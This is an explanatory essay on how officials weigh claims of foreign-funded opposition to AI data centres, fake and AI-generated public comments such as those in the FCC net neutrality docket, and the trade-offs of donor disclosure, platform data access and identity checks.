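On 4 June 2026, three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to FBI director Kash Patel and the co-chairs of the president's science and technology council. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*.

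Most of the lawmakers' evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, pointed out that neither group had established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. The groups' reports described funding relationships, similar messages and shared goals. The lawmakers also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, as Walker reported. That figure measures how much the opposition achieved, but it isn't evidence of who was behind it.

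The claims grew stronger as people repeated them, though nobody added any evidence. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute had left it to investigators to decide whether anyone was formally coordinating. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, said that Chinese-backed entities "may be" trying to influence decisions about data centres, then said that Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign". TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the letter and called the evidence "compelling".

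Food & Water Watch called the letter's claims "disingenuous attacks" and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution. President Trump, asked that day whether he worried that China was funding the movement, said, "No, I'm not worried about it." The committee was considering ways to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres, so its members evidently thought at least one of the opponents' complaints deserved an answer.

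More letters followed. The table below takes the July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden and the other four from ICNL's *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a list kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which supports laws that protect civil society:

| Date in 2026 | Who wrote to whom | Evidence cited | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | House Energy and Commerce leaders to the FBI and White House advisers | Bitcoin Policy Institute, Power the Future | A briefing |
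| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton to the Justice Department | Reports of Chinese campaigns, and material from groups Neville Roy Singham funds | A full investigation |
| 21 July | Rep. Lance Gooden and five colleagues to the Justice Department | OpenAI, Bitcoin Policy Institute, congressional testimony, Fox News | An investigation of undisclosed foreign influence |
| 10 September | House Science Committee to the Sierra Club, 350.org and others | Bitcoin Policy Institute, American Energy Institute, Americans for Public Trust | Records on foreign funders |
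| 23 September | The chairmen of the House Ways and Means and China committees to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | OpenAI, Bitcoin Policy Institute | An investigation of nonprofits' tax exemptions |

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's work appears in at least four of these five letters, so together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. An official who received several of them might instead think that several committees had reached the same conclusion independently.

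In the September letter, Jason Smith of Ways and Means and John Moolenaar of the China committee accused nonprofits of "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction". Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, describe the alleged campaign as combining tax-exempt organisations and social media. The two main sources each support a different part of that claim. OpenAI had found covert Chinese accounts but hadn't connected them to any American nonprofit. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had documented open campaigns by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, without showing that China paid for them. The party probably has no charitable status to lose, because it is an unincorporated political party, as the letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden notes.

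American charities can take sides in a dispute over a data centre. The tax code bars them from campaigning for or against candidates and limits how much they can lobby, but a group doesn't lose its tax exemption for being wrong about water use. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026), the same two chairmen had written to the Treasury and the IRS in April about groups allegedly linked to China. That letter had a clearer legal basis because it cited a New York Times investigation that had identified at least 53 charities that endorsed or raised money for candidates.

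### Objections and results

Smith had earlier called on the Treasury to strip groups of their tax exemptions. "We've tracked down Chinese money," he said in an interview in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. The groups he singled out received money from Singham, who is American, and nobody has shown publicly that the money came from Beijing. Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, warned that using the IRS against people one dislikes breeds distrust of the agency, and that the tactic "could be used against you when you are out of power".

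In August the New York Post had reported that Treasury officials were planning a larger crackdown on left-leaning nonprofits, and Democrats were already objecting. In a letter of 1 September, Reps. Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell complained that the IRS hadn't answered any of the sixteen questions they had sent it in April (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026). They cited section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for the president, the vice-president, the Treasury secretary or their staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The law doesn't cover members of Congress, so Smith and Moolenaar could make their request, but the Treasury secretary could face prosecution if he ordered the audits.

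In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators recalled the 2013 scandal over how the IRS treated conservative groups' applications. Republicans said then that politics must never influence tax enforcement. Doggett and Sewell also noted that the president of DonorsTrust had joined the head of the more liberal MacArthur Foundation in defending charities from government pressure. DonorsTrust had also funded the American Energy Institute, whose report the House Science Committee cited nine days later.

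Smith's committee subpoenaed three groups in Singham's network in July, though its investigation had begun before the data-centre dispute. Manolo De Los Santos, who directs one of them, called his subpoena part of a "wholesale political attack on free speech" (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). According to ICNL, the committee wrote again on 13 October and appeared to threaten to question the groups' staff under oath.

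None of the letters seems to have produced a public finding that China directed or paid for opposition to an American data centre. On 3 December Rep. Pat Fallon, who had signed Gooden's letter in July, asked the Justice Department to look into a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center*). The project appears to be the one in Prince George's County, where the socialist party did lead the opposition. To prosecute under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the department would have to show that the campaigners acted at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control. Neither a shared goal nor a donation without instructions would be enough.

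### Twenty-two million comments

Officials also have to decide how much weight to give large numbers of messages. American agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. The process isn't a vote, so a single comment that identifies a mistake in a rule can matter more than a large number that only express opposition.

The best-known test came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake:

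| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people who hadn't agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented people |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented people |

The broadband campaign spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. Its contractors hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all the firms faked people's consent. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though she said they had ignored warning signs. The student used software to submit his comments and needed no organisation. Both sides had fake comments, so an observer who looked at only one side's could have accused that side of manufacturing its support.

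Genuine commenters fairly clearly opposed repeal of the net neutrality rules. In 2018 Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, filtered out duplicates and form letters and found that 99.7 per cent of the roughly 800,000 unique comments opposed it. But even a docket without fake or duplicate comments doesn't measure public opinion. A University of Maryland survey in December 2017 was a better measure. It gave a sample of voters the arguments on both sides before asking their opinion, and 83 per cent opposed repeal.

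The FCC repealed the rules that month by three votes to two, and said it had relied on the substance of the comments rather than their number. The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, since the commission's majority had favoured repeal from the beginning, but they made it easy for both sides to dismiss the real ones.

### Asking the people named

An agency can check whether comments are genuine by contacting a sample of the people who supposedly sent them. The Wall Street Journal did this in 2017 with a comment that appeared 818,000 times on the FCC's site and supported repealing net neutrality rules. It emailed a survey to 531,000 of the addresses attached to the comment. Of the 2,757 people who replied, 72 per cent said they had nothing to do with it.

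Asking the people named on comments whether they sent them can reveal a difference that comparing the texts can't. Eight hundred thousand identical comments could come from union members using a template or from a firm with a stolen mailing list. The union members would confirm sending the comment, while people on the stolen list would be surprised to hear about it.

The main weakness of surveying commenters is that few people reply. Only about one in 190 replied to the Journal's survey, and someone whose name had been stolen may have been more likely to answer than someone who had sent the comment and forgotten it. A smaller sample with persistent follow-up is better. For example, if an agency picked 400 commenters at random, reached 300 by email and telephone, and 240 of them denied writing their comments, the denial rate would be 80 per cent among those it reached. The rate in the whole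 sample would be between 60 per cent, if the other 100 all wrote their comments, and 85 per cent, if none did. With a one-in-190 response rate, the range would run from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

The check gets no denials from invented people, because they never reply. The student's 7.7 million comments would have led to bounced or unanswered emails, so an agency should record undeliverable addresses as well as denials.

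Contacting the people named on public comments has become a more useful check, because AI lets a campaign give each impersonated person a different message. In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to cut pollution from gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that they had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy campaigns. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named, and at least three said they hadn't written the comments. Those denials show that some comments were false, but three is far too few to estimate what share were. The regulator's board rejected the rules, and there is no way to know how its members would have voted without the comments.

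### How agencies treat mass and AI-written comments

Agencies had reason to worry about AI text before ChatGPT. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an earlier language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website. They made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments received. When he asked people to tell the AI comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

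In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It suggested that agencies use software to group identical comments and that they let people request the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. Grouping saves staff time, but officials may then read a template only once, alongside a count of the identical copies.

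There is some evidence that officials discount such messages. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns directed at the Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016, and found that the agency was less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. The format may not be the reason, because mass campaigns often ask an agency to abandon or greatly strengthen a rule, while technical comments tend to ask for smaller changes that are easier to make.

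Congressional offices seem to make a similar distinction. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains those offices, about nine in ten staff members said individually written emails would have some influence on an undecided lawmaker, while only a little more than half said so about form emails. The staff members were describing their own offices, so they may have exaggerated how carefully anyone reads the mail. If AI assistants let every supporter send a different letter, the distinction will become much less useful.

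The British consultation on copyright and AI is the best example in AI policy of a government handling template responses well. The government had proposed to let AI companies train on published work unless the copyright owners opted out. Officials read every response, including the quarter that drew on templates, and published a breakdown. Of those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted AI companies to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's proposal.

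The templates probably didn't change that result. Even if every template response had come from a supporter of licensing and officials had discarded them all, removing 25 of every 100 responses would have left 63 supporters among 75, or 84 per cent. This calculation is approximate because the two percentages have slightly different bases, but officials can use it to check quickly whether a dispute over template letters matters to the result. The respondents were mainly people with something at stake, so 88 per cent doesn't describe British opinion as a whole. The government later said that it no longer had a preferred option.

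The White House was less open about its own process. Early in 2025 it asked for ideas for a national AI plan and published the 10,068 comments it received. It released the plan in July without explaining how officials had weighed the comments. Officials had no legal duty to respond, because a request for information isn't a proposed rule, but commenters couldn't tell whether officials had read, counted or ignored their arguments.

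### What accusations do to the public

Exposing a real covert campaign can hurt groups that had no part in it. In survey experiments by the sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le (*Poisoning the Well*, 2023), participants who learned that an advocacy group was a front for a hidden sponsor lost trust in that group and in advocacy groups in general. The child-safety groups that joined a coalition without knowing that OpenAI funded it could therefore lose public trust both through their link to OpenAI and through growing suspicion of groups like theirs.

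The experiment measured opinions just after people had read about a front group. It can't show how long the suspicion lasts, or whether people who know a local group personally would become suspicious of it too.

False accusations can benefit the person who makes them. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno call this the liar's dividend, and they measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about politicians' real scandals and then saw different invented responses. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or said nothing, including among supporters of the other party. Denials worked both when they suggested that nobody could be sure what was true and when they accused opponents of spreading lies and urged supporters to rally against them.

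O'Leary's accusation resembled the second kind, because he told people that hostile outsiders were behind the criticism of his project. But in the experiments, denials also did little against video evidence. Opponents of data centres have plenty of it, and Walker notes that videos of real people crowding into council meetings are easy to find online.

Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt what is real. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran two survey experiments on warnings about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. The warnings didn't help participants spot fakes, but made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos. An announcement about 200 fake accounts could similarly make readers doubt real residents, especially if it gives no way to tell the two apart.

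None of these experiments tested the accusation that a foreign government is behind a protest movement, and the polls offer only indirect evidence of its effect. Burgum and O'Leary made their claims in May 2026, between the two University of Pennsylvania surveys that showed local opposition rising. The accusations evidently didn't reverse the trend, but opposition might have risen faster without them.

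Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute supports building data centres and thinks that accusing China of astroturfing the anxiety over AI harms his own side. In a post that NOTUS quoted, he wrote that pretending China is doing so is "the surest path to failure". A lawmaker who believes the accusation may investigate nonprofits when the effort would be better spent on electricity prices.

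Accusations may also silence people. In *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, Andy Lee Roth of the media-watch group Project Censored argues that critics may censor themselves for fear of being called foreign agents or dupes. He adds that Alethea's analysis covered data centres, so it can't justify dismissing other criticisms of AI systems, such as that they worsen inequality. Roth doesn't measure self-censorship, which is hard to observe because it consists of things people didn't say. Researchers could look for it by comparing turnout at hearings in counties where officials accused opponents with turnout in similar counties where they didn't.

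### Making sponsors name themselves

Disclosure rules work best against sponsors who pay real people, because those payments go through organisations that file records. The rules would do nothing about the ChatGPT accounts, whose operators were already lying about who they were. The House Ways and Means Committee considered bills on transparency in the tax-exempt sector in July 2026, according to its *Chairman Smith Opening Statement* (2026).

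Two Supreme Court decisions limit what such laws can require. In 1956 Alabama sued the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation that had supported the Montgomery bus boycott. An official accused it of being an outside group stirring up local protest, but the legal ground for the suit was that the NAACP was a New York corporation that hadn't registered to do business in Alabama. A court ordered the group to hand over its records, and fined it $100,000 when it refused to name its local members. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the group, which had shown that members lost their jobs and received threats when their names became public.

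In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a California rule requiring charities to give the state attorney general the names of their largest contributors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state promised to keep the names private but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these filings online. It collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation, and it could instead have asked for them only when it had reason to suspect a particular charity.

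A law requiring every group with an opinion on data centres to publish its donors would probably fail the same test. Courts have upheld narrower disclosure rules, including those for paid lobbyists and sponsors of election advertising. Congress could extend these rules to people paid to promote a particular message. That would cover the influencers hired for Build American AI without identifying people who give to a group's general funds.

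A rule that required disclosure only of gifts above $10,000 would reveal the farm bureau that helped the Oklahoma residents fighting Google, while protecting small donors such as the neighbours who contributed. But it would miss a sponsor who split a large gift among several organisations, unless those organisations had to report the original source.

Even confidential reporting to the government carries risks. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, opposes wider reporting and points to Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who stole tax returns, including the president's, between 2017 and 2019. Donors to unpopular causes have the most to lose from such a leak. A privacy group has told a federal court in Washington that the existing IRS rule on reporting donors violates the First Amendment, according to Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court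 Told*.

### Letting researchers see platform data

Access to platform data would let outside researchers properly check claims like X's about the bot farm. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, some of it not public, for studying risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has no equivalent law.

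Giving researchers access to platform data can lead to misuse. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic who had collected it with a personality quiz. Investigators of coordinated accounts would also look at many innocent people's records, because detection tools make mistakes and open campaigns resemble covert ones.

Several precautions would reduce the risk. Researchers could work on the platform's own computers and take away only results, as they already do with some tax and medical records. The platform could replace names with codes and show whether accounts share a device without revealing which device. Researchers could also withhold the names of suspected accounts until someone has checked them by hand. These limits would slow research, but investigators would still have most of what they need to judge whether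 a group of accounts is coordinated.

### Checking who is speaking

Identity checks are the most direct way to stop fake personas, but they also pose the greatest danger to anonymous speech. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A resident whose employer hopes to build a data centre may also have reason to leave her name off a leaflet opposing the project.

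From 2007, South Korea required big websites to verify users' identities before they could post. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9 to 13.0 per cent in the following year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement in 2012, finding that it restricted speech without a clear benefit. A real-name rule might work better against the fake accounts used in covert campaigns than against malicious comments. But a contractor with money can get around it by buying or stealing verified accounts, which an ordinary dissenter usually can't do.

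In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are real and haven't already registered, without revealing their identity. If the credentials worked, one operator could no longer run fifty accounts alone. But people without the right documents or telephones could lose access, and whoever issued the credentials would have great power over who could speak. Paid influencers would still pass the check, since they are real people.

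The need for a check also depends on the setting. A county board represents residents, so it has a reason to ask whether a speaker lives in the county, while a social network has little reason to know where its users live. The board can ask for an address without publishing it, and can also hear outsiders if it records them separately.

An agency could send a confirmation email to the address given with each written comment and count only the comments that someone confirms. That would add a step for genuine commenters and would not stop an operator who controlled thousands of working addresses. But the student would have needed working email accounts for the invented people, and many of the people whose names the marketing firms used would have found out at once.
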